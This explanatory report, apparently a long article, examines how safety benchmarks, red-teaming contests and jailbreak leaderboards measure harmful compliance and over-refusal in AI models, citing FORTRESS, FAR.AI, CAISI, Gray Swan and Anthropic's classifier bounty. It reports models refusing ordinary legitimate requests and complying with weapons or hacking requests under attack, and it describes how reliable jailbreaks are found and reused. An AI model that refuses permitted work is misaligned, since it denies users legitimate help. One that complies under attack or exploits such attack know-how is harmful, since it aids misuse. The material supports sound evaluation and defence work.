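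Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 18.65 on FORTRESS, although FAR.AI's attacks obtained harmful help from it in up to 99.4% of attempts. These results can both be right because the attacks were different. Red teamers wrote the FORTRESS prompts in March and April 2025, so developers have had time to train their models against them, while FAR.AI looked for attacks that worked on this model.

### Prompts that a filter blocks

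Some developers' filters block a prompt before the model can respond. On the leaderboard, a blocked adversarial prompt gets a harm score of 0, but a blocked harmless prompt doesn't count as a refusal. A filter that blocked every prompt would therefore score a perfect 0 for both harm and refusals, even though the harmless prompts are included to detect refusals of legitimate requests.

A less extreme filter can also distort the comparison. Suppose it blocks 60 of 500 harmless prompts and the model refuses another 10. The over-refusal score would be 2%, even though users would get no answer to 14% of the prompts.

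Scale AI's rule counts blocked adversarial prompts as refusals but leaves blocked harmless prompts out of the count, which favours companies with aggressive filters. A tester measuring the model's own judgement might reasonably exclude the blocked harmless prompts, but should then exclude the blocked adversarial ones too, because the filter did the blocking in both cases. If the aim is to measure the product, both kinds of block should count as refusals.

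### DualChem's ambiguous questions

FORTRESS labels every prompt in advance as harmful or harmless. Many real chemistry questions fit neither label, because a graduate student with a failed experiment and someone making a weapon could ask for the same advice. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a set of 600 such questions. DualChem is the first product of an agreement that Scale AI signed in February 2025 with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Government specialists advised on its scope and categories.

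Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the DualChem questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The subjects include molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. The questions contain no attack and no explicit harmful purpose, so DualChem tests whether a model will give an answer that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and how good that answer is. It doesn't compare legitimate and harmful versions of the same question.

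More than 30 models had an average accuracy of about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. These figures measure knowledge of chemistry, so they can't be used as compliance rates. They also depend on how the grader treats refusals. If a model refuses 20% of the questions and correctly answers 60% of the rest, its accuracy is 48% if refusals count as wrong answers and 60% if they are excluded. The announcement doesn't specify which method Scale AI used, and it gives no refusal rates.

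To measure uplift, Scale AI had people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry attempt dual-use tasks. They scored about 32% without a language model and about 48% with one, a relative increase of half. However, Scale AI's announcement doesn't specify whether the people without a model could search the web. If they couldn't, a search engine alone might have provided some of the 16-point gain. The announcement also omits the number of participants, which readers would need to calculate a confidence interval.

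A similar biology study, *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), gave its control group internet access and found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as that group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This doesn't mean models help more in biology than in chemistry, because DualChem's participants had chemistry degrees and their starting score of 32% could rise by a factor of at most about 3.1. The biology study also found that models working alone often beat the novices using them. The same may be true in chemistry, where the assisted participants scored 48% and the best model scored 67%.

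In DualChem, models often recognised a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Sehwag reports only a weak connection between identifying a risk and refusing, and suggests that refusals alone may not be a sufficient safeguard. In the biology study, 89.6% of participants likewise reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse.

Whether those answers are failures is debatable. Each question could come from a legitimate researcher, so a model that refused them all would be useless for much ordinary laboratory work. The test's design may also partly explain the weak correlation. Chemists chose all 600 questions for their ambiguity, so the questions probably vary less in risk than real requests do, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

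A better test of judgement is whether a model can identify the most serious dual-use questions. Scale AI had models rate the severity of scenarios that experts had labelled benign or harmful, and the models' ratings matched the experts' only weakly. If a developer told such a model to refuse only the most serious questions, it would probably refuse many of the wrong ones.

### The Safety Index and its weights

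When a test scores risk and over-refusal separately, readers have to decide how to weigh them. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines the two in one number. The company, which compares AI models, calculates the index from four public tests, including an adapted version of FORTRESS, and one of its own that applies common attacks. A model's FORTRESS score and its Safety Index are therefore not independent evidence.

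The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. In its simplest form, a weighted mean of this kind is

score = w × harmful requests refused + (1 − w) × harmless requests answered

where w is the weight on refusing harm, from 0 to 1.

The choice of w can change which model ranks higher. The next table applies the formula to three models from the FORTRESS paper and to a hypothetical model that refuses everything. This example uses 100 minus the risk score as a stand-in for the percentage of harmful requests refused.

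| Weight on refusing harm | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 60.7 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 82.8 | 84.9 | 52.9 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 83.6 | 83.3 | 45.2 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 37.4 | 80 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 7.6 points better than o1 at refusing harmful prompts but 16.6 points worse at answering harmless ones. It scores higher overall only if refusing harmful prompts has a weight of about 0.69 or more, meaning that one point on the first measure counts for at least 2.2 on the second.

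The last column shows a weakness of the ordinary weighted mean. At any weight above about 0.56, a model that refuses everything scores higher than DeepSeek-R1, and at 0.8 it scores almost as high as o1. HiveTrace, a leaderboard for safety filters, avoids this by using a harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two percentages divided by their sum. A model that refuses everything then scores 0, because it answers no harmless requests. By the same formula, o1 would score 85.8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81.9 and DeepSeek-R1 36.0.

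No formula of this kind accounts for how common harmful requests are. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 chemistry questions is harmful, and that the FORTRESS scores hold for all of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then give about one fewer harmful answer than o1 in every 13,000 questions, and would refuse about 2,200 more legitimate ones. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for a nerve agent but probably isn't for a common drug, and a single weight for all subjects can't reflect the difference.

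Artificial Analysis limits the problem by including only harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. Refusal is clearly the right response to such requests, so weighting it heavily is easier to defend. The index is therefore of little use for ambiguous questions like those in DualChem. The company plans to add more nuanced harms later.

It also tests closed and open-weight models under different conditions. It accesses closed models through their developers' services, where filters may be active, but runs open-weight models on local hardware without safety classifiers. It aims to simulate what a motivated person could do with each model, and such a person would be unlikely to install a filter on a downloaded copy. The difference is fair for that purpose. If anything, the test makes open-weight models look safer than they are, since users can also retrain them to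 stop refusing.

A company choosing a model for its own product could put a filter in front of an open-weight model, but the index doesn't show how the combination would perform.

### Counting partial and safe answers

All these scores are harder to interpret when a model neither refuses nor fully complies. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published with GPT-5 in August 2025, describes training that encourages such answers. Its example is a question about igniting fireworks, which could come from someone planning a display or someone building a bomb. A model trained only to comply or refuse has to decide based on the person's apparent intent. With safe completion, the model is trained to give the most helpful answer it can within safety limits, such as general information without operational details. OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared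 with refusal-based training.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In an invented example, a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, answers 30 with safe general information and provides a full procedure for 10. The failure rate is 40% if every answer except a refusal counts as a failure, but 10% if only harmful help does. Under a FORTRESS-style rubric, the risk score is 16 if each of the 30 general answers gets "yes" on one question in five and each of the 10 full procedures gets "yes" on every question.

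One reason to count every response except a refusal as compliance is that graders recognise refusals more easily. In the FORTRESS paper, GPT-4o-mini identified refusals with 95.47% accuracy, while the rubric verdicts of the panel of stronger models matched people's 89.05% of the time, although the samples were different. Another reason is that someone might ask ten narrow questions and combine the partial answers into something that no single answer contained. A test that sends each prompt only once, as FORTRESS does, would miss this. Refusing a request that has no legitimate purpose also does no harm to honest users.

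One argument for counting only harmful help is that safeguards are meant to prevent harm. A person who asks about a dangerous drug and receives overdose advice is no closer to making the drug and may be safer. Penalising such answers gives developers a reason to return to blanket refusals, which also block legitimate requests. However, counting only harmful help requires the grader to know which information is safe. This is hard in cases like the one SecureBio found, where GPT-6.2 Astra helped with a harmless substitute.

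Graded scores don't force every answer into one of two categories. *SciHazard* (2026), a test covering 12 disciplines, argues that both yes-or-no classifiers and model graders with general rubrics lack scientific expertise and tend to judge by surface features. Its grader compares each answer with reference material retrieved for that question, and it agreed with experts more closely than the alternatives in the study. But as with StrongREJECT, an average of graded scores can hide a few complete procedures among many refusals.

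Partial answers cause the opposite problem with legitimate requests. If a chemist asks for a purification procedure and receives only general advice, a refusal checker counts the request as answered. A developer could therefore lower a model's over-refusal score by replacing refusals with vague answers, without making the model more helpful. A tester who accepts safe partial answers to harmful requests should also check whether the answers to harmless requests are useful.

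Testers can publish separate figures for refusals, safe partial answers and harmful help, so that readers can choose which rule to apply. If those figures are 60, 30 and 10, as in the invented case, readers can calculate either failure rate. They can also see whether a new version of the model has started to give safe or harmful answers where it used to refuse.

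## Direct requests and attacks on the same model

A model's measured compliance rate can depend heavily on whether testers ask for harmful help directly or use an attack. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026), FAR.AI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests but up to 99.4% of requests that used an attack. FAR.AI's earlier *Security Stress Test* found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every direct request but complied 98% to 100% of the time under attack, depending on the subject. Someone who saw only the rates for direct requests would rank both models among the safest available.

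### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, the US government published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The tests were run by CAISI (then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), the part of NIST that also has an agreement with Scale AI on DualChem. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives two headline figures, both measured under a common attack. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

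NIST's announcement doesn't specify the requests, how many there were, the attack or the grader. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If CAISI had sent only 20 requests to each side and counted 19 successes on one and 2 on the other, the exact 95% confidence intervals would be 75% to 100% and 1% to 32%.

The 94% is harder to interpret. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* mentions phishing and malware among the requests, so the rate is probably a poor measure of compliance with chemistry requests in particular. "Responded" could also include answers with nothing useful in them. Without a response rate for direct requests, nobody can tell how much the attack contributed. In SOSBench, the original R1 gave harmful answers to 84.9% of direct requests, so a DeepSeek model might have scored high here with hardly any attack.

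The 8% figure also depends on the attack. If it is a plain average over all four American models, none of them can have complied more than 32% of the time. Less than two weeks later, in October 2025, NBC News reported that the two gpt-oss models had complied in 97.2% of tries under a different attack. CAISI's result shows that one common attack worked far better on DeepSeek's models than on the American ones, but another attack could have narrowed the gap considerably.

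TechRepublic also says that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI most likely ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers and accessed the closed models through their developers' services, as it did in a later evaluation.

### Changes in the 2026 evaluations

CAISI has become faster. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that the centre tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months. In 2026, CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 22 days after its release. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute came out four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, according to Forkast.

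Much of this newer work concerns general ability or hacking. In the test of Kimi K3, for example, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Of CAISI's evaluations, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closest to testing requests for dangerous synthesis instructions. It includes a private set of sensitive biology questions but no equivalent set for chemistry.

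The assessment improves on the DeepSeek announcement. CAISI sent the requests both with and without an attack, and chose the most effective of 30 public attacks for each model in the hacking test. Model graders recorded whether each answer fully complied. They also used a rubric written for each question to measure how many of the relevant keywords the answer contained, so an answer that agreed to help but gave no information would score low on detail. CAISI notes that the biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy.

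GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. The attacks didn't help much and often made its answers less detailed, similar to the loss of ability that Souly and colleagues described. On hacking, the model refused most openly malicious requests, with or without an attack, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits for no stated bad purpose. A model can therefore refuse most blunt requests and still cooperate fully with the same kind of work when the request doesn't mention a crime.

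Choosing the best of 30 attacks can inflate the result if the tester chooses and measures on the same requests. The hacking set had only 30 requests, so if every attack really worked 10% of the time, the luckiest of 30 would typically succeed on about seven requests, or 23%. This estimate treats the attacks as unrelated, which overstates the effect somewhat. In its tests of agent hijacking, where hidden instructions divert a model from its task, CAISI guarded against this inflation by choosing attacks on one set and measuring them on another. CAISI doesn't mention such a split in its description of the safeguard tests.

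A fixed list of public attacks can also miss better ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and tested hacking rather than chemistry. GLM-5.3 may also have weaker safeguards than GLM-5.2.

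### The price of a reliable attack

A compliance rate under attack doesn't show how hard the attack was to find. In July 2026, FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard, which estimates that difficulty in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe a toolkit that combines 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into complete attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 assembled by an experienced red teamer.

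An attack counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject. The 360 requests cover chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking, with 72 requests each, so an attack has to succeed on at least 54 in one subject. Half of the requests are technical ones that outside experts reviewed, and the other half state a harmful purpose more openly. The experts agreed least about chemistry and explosives, where a procedure often has a legitimate use too.

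Running every attack on every request would take too many resources, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. Attacks that worked on at least four went on to 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least 12 of these went on to the full 72. An attack that works 75% of the time has only about a 3% chance of failing the first screen.

In its simplest form, the conversion into dollars is

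cost of a reliable attack = cost of testing one candidate ÷ share of candidates that prove reliable

Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were reliable against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's estimates of $58 per reliable attack for Grok and $278 for Gemini therefore imply a little under $4 per candidate for Grok and about $5 for Gemini. These costs per candidate are approximate because Timm and colleagues also correct for redundant candidates.

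| Model | Reliable attacks among 1,000 random ones | Reliable attacks among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The Gemini figure is based on only 18 successes, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about $180 to $440, which is still above Grok's range of roughly $46 to $74. But few people planning an attack would care about the difference between $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Having to spend $14,000 instead might deter an individual, though not a well-funded group.

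FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the Grok result by describing the $58 attack as working in every subject tested. Timm and colleagues count an attack even if it is reliable in only one subject. Most of the attacks from the random search were reliable in only one, and none of the expert's 500 attacks was reliable against Grok 4.5 in biology. Grok was cheapest to attack in hacking, at $24.

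The dollar figures are also based on an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and picks combinations at random. An attacker without the toolkit would have to build one, and an experienced attacker would waste fewer tries. The expert's candidates were reliable 77% of the time against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for the random ones. Timm and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models, not as absolute prices.

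### Missed successes and the 75% threshold

GPT-5.4-mini checks whether each answer complies, stays on the subject of the request and contains at least half of the harmful details listed in that request's rubric. An answer counts as a success if it passes all three checks. FAR.AI's red team hand-labelled 600 answers to validate the checks, which wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the true successes.

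Those misses make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%, according to the formula for grader error. In biology, where the grader missed about a third of successes, even an attack that always worked would score only about 48 out of 72 on average, below the required 54.

The misses can't be that common for every attack, because the expert's candidates included ten that passed in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. The best attacks probably produce fuller answers, which are easier to recognise. Still, the counts of reliable attacks are more likely to be too low than too high. Chemistry may be an exception, because the grader wrongly flagged 7.6% of failed attempts there, the highest share of any subject.

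Timm and colleagues acknowledge the missed successes but argue that they don't change how the models compare. This argument is convincing for large gaps between models, but less so for a claim that a model has no reliable attacks in one subject, particularly biology.

### A model that held

None of the 1,500 attacks reached the threshold in any subject against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence of strong safeguards, since the same attacks often worked on two other leading models. The researchers also screened Fable and Sol at a medium level of reasoning, which they expect to be easier to attack than the high level they used for Grok and Gemini.

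Despite this result, the two models may have given some harmful help. An attack that worked on 60% of chemistry requests would not be counted, even though it might be enough for someone with a single question. The high threshold makes more sense for a weapons project, which needs answers to many questions in a row.

A reliable attack may still exist even though none was found among 1,000 random candidates. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to 0.3% of all combinations being reliable. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be at least 300,000 reliable attacks. The $14,000 figure is therefore a lower limit on what random search would probably cost. The true cost could be far higher, and if no reliable attack exists, the figure is meaningless.

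Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. They say these attacks cost much more to run but can work particularly well on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. A skilled attacker might therefore get past the safeguards for less than $14,000 by using an adaptive attack, which the leaderboard doesn't cover.

FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on the same set of attacks. Under version 1.0, no known or easily found version of these attacks should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Developers could meet the standard with defences that their competitors have already described and deployed, so it is hard to argue that the standard is too demanding. FAR.AI says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure.

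### Careless users, determined users and the effort between

Some of the people who give up after a refusal are careless or impulsive, and some don't know that attacks exist. The direct rate is the one that applies to them. If a share s of the people with harmful requests have a working attack and use it, the overall rate is

(1 − s) × direct rate + s × rate under attack

If a model complies with 0.3% of direct requests and 99.4% of requests that use an attack, its overall compliance rate is about 1.3% when one person in 100 uses the attack and about 10% when one in ten does. The attack accounts for most of the overall rate in both cases. Halving the direct rate to 0.15% would lower the overall rate by less than 0.15 percentage points, while making the attack harder to find could lower it by much more.

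The cost of finding an attack helps to estimate s, which neither rate measures. When Timm and colleagues sent the chemistry and explosives requests without an attack, every model refused almost all of them. Judged by direct rates alone, the four models on the leaderboard would have looked about equally safe, but finding a reliable attack on either of the two strongest cost at least 240 times as much as finding one on the weakest.

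Evaluators can measure effort in time as well as money. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the work needed to defeat some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though every system eventually failed. Contests with many human testers can also measure effort in hours or attempts. Working time may be the better measure where skill is scarcer than money, but it depends heavily on who does the work.

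All these measures apply to the first person to find an attack. Until the developer blocks it, anyone else can copy it for almost nothing. *Security Stress Test* found that an attack published for the previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so finding one cost close to nothing from the day of release. Cost estimates are most informative when the developer monitors for new attacks and repairs its safeguards quickly. They also leave out the risk of losing an account or being reported to the police, which may deter some people more than a $278 bill.

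### Bare weights against filtered services

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, so only their trained refusals could block a request. It tested the American models through their developers' services, where any filters the developers had set up for the public could also block requests.

CAISI made this choice to match how people would encounter each kind of model, much as in Artificial Analysis's Safety Index. Anyone with the weights can also remove the trained refusals, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easy the models are to misuse. The developer chose to publish the weights and can't recall them, so it seems reasonable to judge the release by what people can do with it.

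Readers may mistake the gap for a measure of how well each company trained its model. Suppose two models both comply with 60% of requests under attack, but one runs behind a filter that blocks 90% of harmful answers. The published rates would be 60% and 6%, even though the models are equally likely to comply. The comparison also doesn't apply to people who use a Chinese model through its developer's own service, which may have filters. CAISI warns that testing through those services could give different results.

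Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. The comparison supports the claim that publishing a model's weights makes more harmful help available than offering another model behind filters, but not that Chinese developers train their models to refuse less well. Many readers would take the second claim from NIST's statement that DeepSeek's models are "far more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks than U.S. models". The 2025 evaluation included an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, and publishing its rate next to DeepSeek's would test that claim more fairly.

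CAISI could also test the closed models without their filters. It already had unfiltered versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which it used in the same assessment to measure what the models can do. Running the biology questions on the filtered and unfiltered versions would show how much of the gap comes from the filters and how much from training.

The AI Security Leaderboard avoids the problem by testing only hosted models, all from American companies. Open weights and the developers' nationality therefore can't explain the gap between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. Both companies could put filters in front of their models, monitor accounts and fix weaknesses after release, yet a $58 search could still reliably defeat one of the two models.

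## Rates per attempt, per person and per hour in red-teaming contests

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests that pay people for getting past AI models' safeguards. The front page of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its public record of test results, gives totals for one of these contests. In it, 4,508 testers sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, and 1,179 of the testers succeeded at least once. The totals stand directly beneath the newest contest, Hazard Hunt November '26, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, so they almost certainly describe it. (The contest's own chart covers 24 models, and the page doesn't account for the other two.)

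The same data give two very different rates:

rate per attempt = 157,308 ÷ 5,700,000 ≈ 2.8%

rate per tester = 1,179 ÷ 4,508 ≈ 26%

The rate per attempt is the share of messages in the contest that succeeded. A developer who expects a million similar messages could use it to estimate the number of harmful answers. The rate per tester is the share of participants who could get past any safeguards at all, which is a closer measure of how rare the skill is.

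Neither rate gives the chance that a particular person will succeed against a particular model. A tester presumably needed only one success against any of the models to be counted in the 26%, and the models differed greatly. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The totals aren't broken down by subject, so they are poor evidence about chemistry.

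Successes were concentrated among a minority of testers, who averaged 133 each. Some were probably the same attack reused on another model, so the number of distinct attacks could be far below 157,308.

This concentration also widens the margin of error. If all 5.7 million messages were independent, the margin for the rate per attempt would be about 0.01 percentage points. But each tester sent 1,264 messages on average, and results from the same tester tend to be similar. Even a correlation of 0.05 between those results gives a design effect of about 64, which widens the margin to about 0.1 points. It would be wider still if a few testers sent most of the messages.

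### Who takes part and what counts as an attempt

The rate per tester depends on who joins. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company added beginner-friendly challenges and training certificates in October 2026. If another 1,000 beginners had entered the November contest and given up after a few failed messages, the rate per tester would have fallen from 26% to 21%, while the rate per attempt would hardly have changed.

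Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. A lower rate per tester in a later contest could therefore mean that safeguards have improved or that the testers are less skilled.

The rate per attempt depends on what the organisers count. In an earlier contest with eight models, Gray Swan logged 4,389 successes in 64,844 submissions, or 6.8%. The models produced 606,345 replies, so the rate per reply was 0.7%. The November rate of 2.8% would suggest that safeguards had improved if compared with the rate per submission, but worsened if compared with the rate per reply. The November rate counts messages, which are closer to replies than to submissions, but the earlier contest was stricter because an attack had to work in every one of several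 test cases.

### The chemical misuse benchmark

Gray Swan reuses attacks from its contests in fixed benchmarks, which it runs on new models. One benchmark, Chemical Misuse Safeguards, measures how well 54 models' safeguards resist attacks that seek help with chemical weapons. The attacks are single messages or conversations. The company keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

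The published rate is the "chance of a break within one attempt". An attempt here is presumably a whole attack, whereas the contest totals count every message, so the two rates aren't on the same scale. These are the results for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

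The front page shows these rates without intervals, sample sizes or a description of the grader. If Gray Swan made 1,000 independent attempts on each model, the exact 95% interval for chemical misuse would be about 0.8% to 2.3% for Astra and 4% to 7% for Neon. Chance could then explain the gap between Astra and Sol, but not the gap between Astra and Neon. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would matter more than chance, since those errors could account for most of Astra's 1.4%.

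The choice of attacks can matter even more. In an earlier contest on AI agents, testers made 1.8 million attacks and succeeded just over 60,000 times, or about 3.3%. The organisers then built a benchmark from the results, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that its attacks had success rates near 100% against every agent. The contest rate includes all the failed attempts people made while looking for an attack that worked, which a benchmark can leave out.

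As with the FORTRESS prompts, developers may have trained newer models against these attacks, and nobody has adapted the attacks to the model under test. NIST values contests because real attackers tailor their attacks to the target.

### The chance of at least one success

A person who fails once can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and the chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^k. Therefore

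chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this formula to the chemical misuse rates.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | 99.7% |

By this calculation, an attacker needs about 50 tries for an even chance of success against Astra and about 12 against Neon. The models look very different after one try or ten, but much less different after 100.

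The formula is correct if every try draws an attack and a request at random from the benchmark. But then the success could be on any request, while a person with a particular question needs that one answered. If requests differ in difficulty, repeated tries at a single request are, on average, less likely to produce a success than the formula implies.

Suppose that half of the requests succeed 2.8% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1.4%, but the chance of success in 50 tries at a randomly chosen request is 38%, not the 51% it would be if every request succeeded 1.4% of the time. If 2% of the requests succeed 70% of the time and the rest never do, the average is again 1.4%, but the chance in 50 tries is only 2%. When success rates differ between requests, using the average for all of them always overstates the chance of success over repeated tries, because extra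 tries add little on easy requests and nothing on impossible ones.

The formula fails badly for the November contest. At 2.8% per message, it predicts that a tester who sent the average number of messages would almost certainly succeed, but 74% of testers never succeeded. The formula would predict the actual success rate of 26% if each tester had sent about 11 messages. Many testers probably sent only a few, and many messages were probably steps in one conversation rather than separate attempts. Testers must also have differed in skill.

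The formula can also underestimate the risk, because people learn from failure. Fredrikson told Kahn that in the first contest, in September 2024, models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic resisted for many hours, but clever testers could usually get past their safeguards within about a day. Applying the formula to the failure rate from the first few hours would have missed this later success. On a commercial service, monitoring lowers the risk. If the developer closes an account after ten tries, the attacker's chance against Astra stays at 13% unless they can open another account.

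### Counting only universal attacks

Anthropic used a much stricter definition of success when it tested a pair of filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters, one for inputs and one for outputs. Both are language models trained on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content (the "constitution").

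The researchers looked for universal attacks, single approaches that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject. They argue that a non-expert needs help with many steps of a weapons project and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Such a person would still be stuck with an attack that works on one question in ten, but a universal attack in effect removes the safeguards.

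In a simple model offered only as an illustration, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If a project fails without a detailed answer to every step, the chance of getting them all falls from 60% for one step to 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, for ten. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which is a poor assumption for a universal attack, because an attack that works on one step then works on the others too.

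Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed by this goal because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. An attack that falls short of the goal, like one that falls short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold, may still be enough for someone with a single question. Testers can show both full and partial success by publishing how many questions each attack got the model to answer, as Sharma and colleagues did.

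Anthropic has since moved further from a plain count. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) reported that the company was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark that scores an attack by its outcome and impact.

### The bug bounty

In a bug bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the filters and offered up to $15,000 for an attack that answered ten set questions. A model grader with a rubric for each question counted an answer if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an average answer from a model without safeguards. Of those invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times.

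Nobody answered all ten questions with one attack. The rule of three gives an upper limit for the true rate, and the limit depends on the denominator:

| Unit | Successes | Total | Approximate upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 0 | 113 | 2.7% |
| Active testers | 0 | 183 | 1.6% |
| Hours of work | 0 | 4,720 | One success per 1,570 hours |

The limit per tester may be the most useful for estimating how many people could do harm. It is compatible with up to 16 successes among 1,000 similar people who put in the same effort, an average of about 26 hours each. Dividing by all 405 people invited would lower the limit to 0.7%, but more than half of them had hardly tried.

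Sharma and colleagues estimated the number of hours by dividing the usage logs into fixed blocks of time, counting the blocks in which each person was active, and calibrating the result against testers' own reports of their hours. The 90% interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and their headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is close to the lower end. They warn that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high. A beginner's first hour also has the same weight as an expert's fortieth in a rate per hour.

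Partial successes were common. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required about as much detail as a model without safeguards gives, no report contained more than five answers, and the best tester got six across several reports. The rewards may partly explain this, because testers earned their money at half detail and had little reason to go further. The questions also varied widely in difficulty. Only four reports contained a successful answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest, so replacing a few questions could have changed the result considerably.

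Sharma and colleagues excluded one report that seemed to answer everything, because it had benefited from a fault in how Anthropic had installed the filters. Excluding it makes sense when testing only the filters, but a test of the whole product should count it, since an attacker wouldn't care which component had failed.

The prototype would also have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which made it impractical for real use. The bounty therefore showed that filters could withstand a large group of motivated testers, but not that they could do so without refusing many ordinary requests.

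### The automated test and false alarms

Sharma and colleagues then built filters that needed less compute and raised fewer false alarms, and tested them automatically on attacks based on ten questions about chemical weapons. Without the filters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help in 86% of attempts. An online summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the test used 10,000 prompts and that the rate with filters was 4.4%.

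The starting rate was high partly because the researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safeguards. In a separate experiment, they replayed a tenth of the queries from the bug bounty, including attempts that had failed. A model without safeguards gave harmful help for only about 16% of these queries, a model with trained refusal for 14%, and a model with both prototype filters for 0.5%. The filters blocked about 95% of the successful attempts in one experiment and 96% in the other, but the remaining rates, 4.4% and 0.5%, differ by a factor of almost nine. The relative reduction is therefore a better summary of the filters' effect than either rate.

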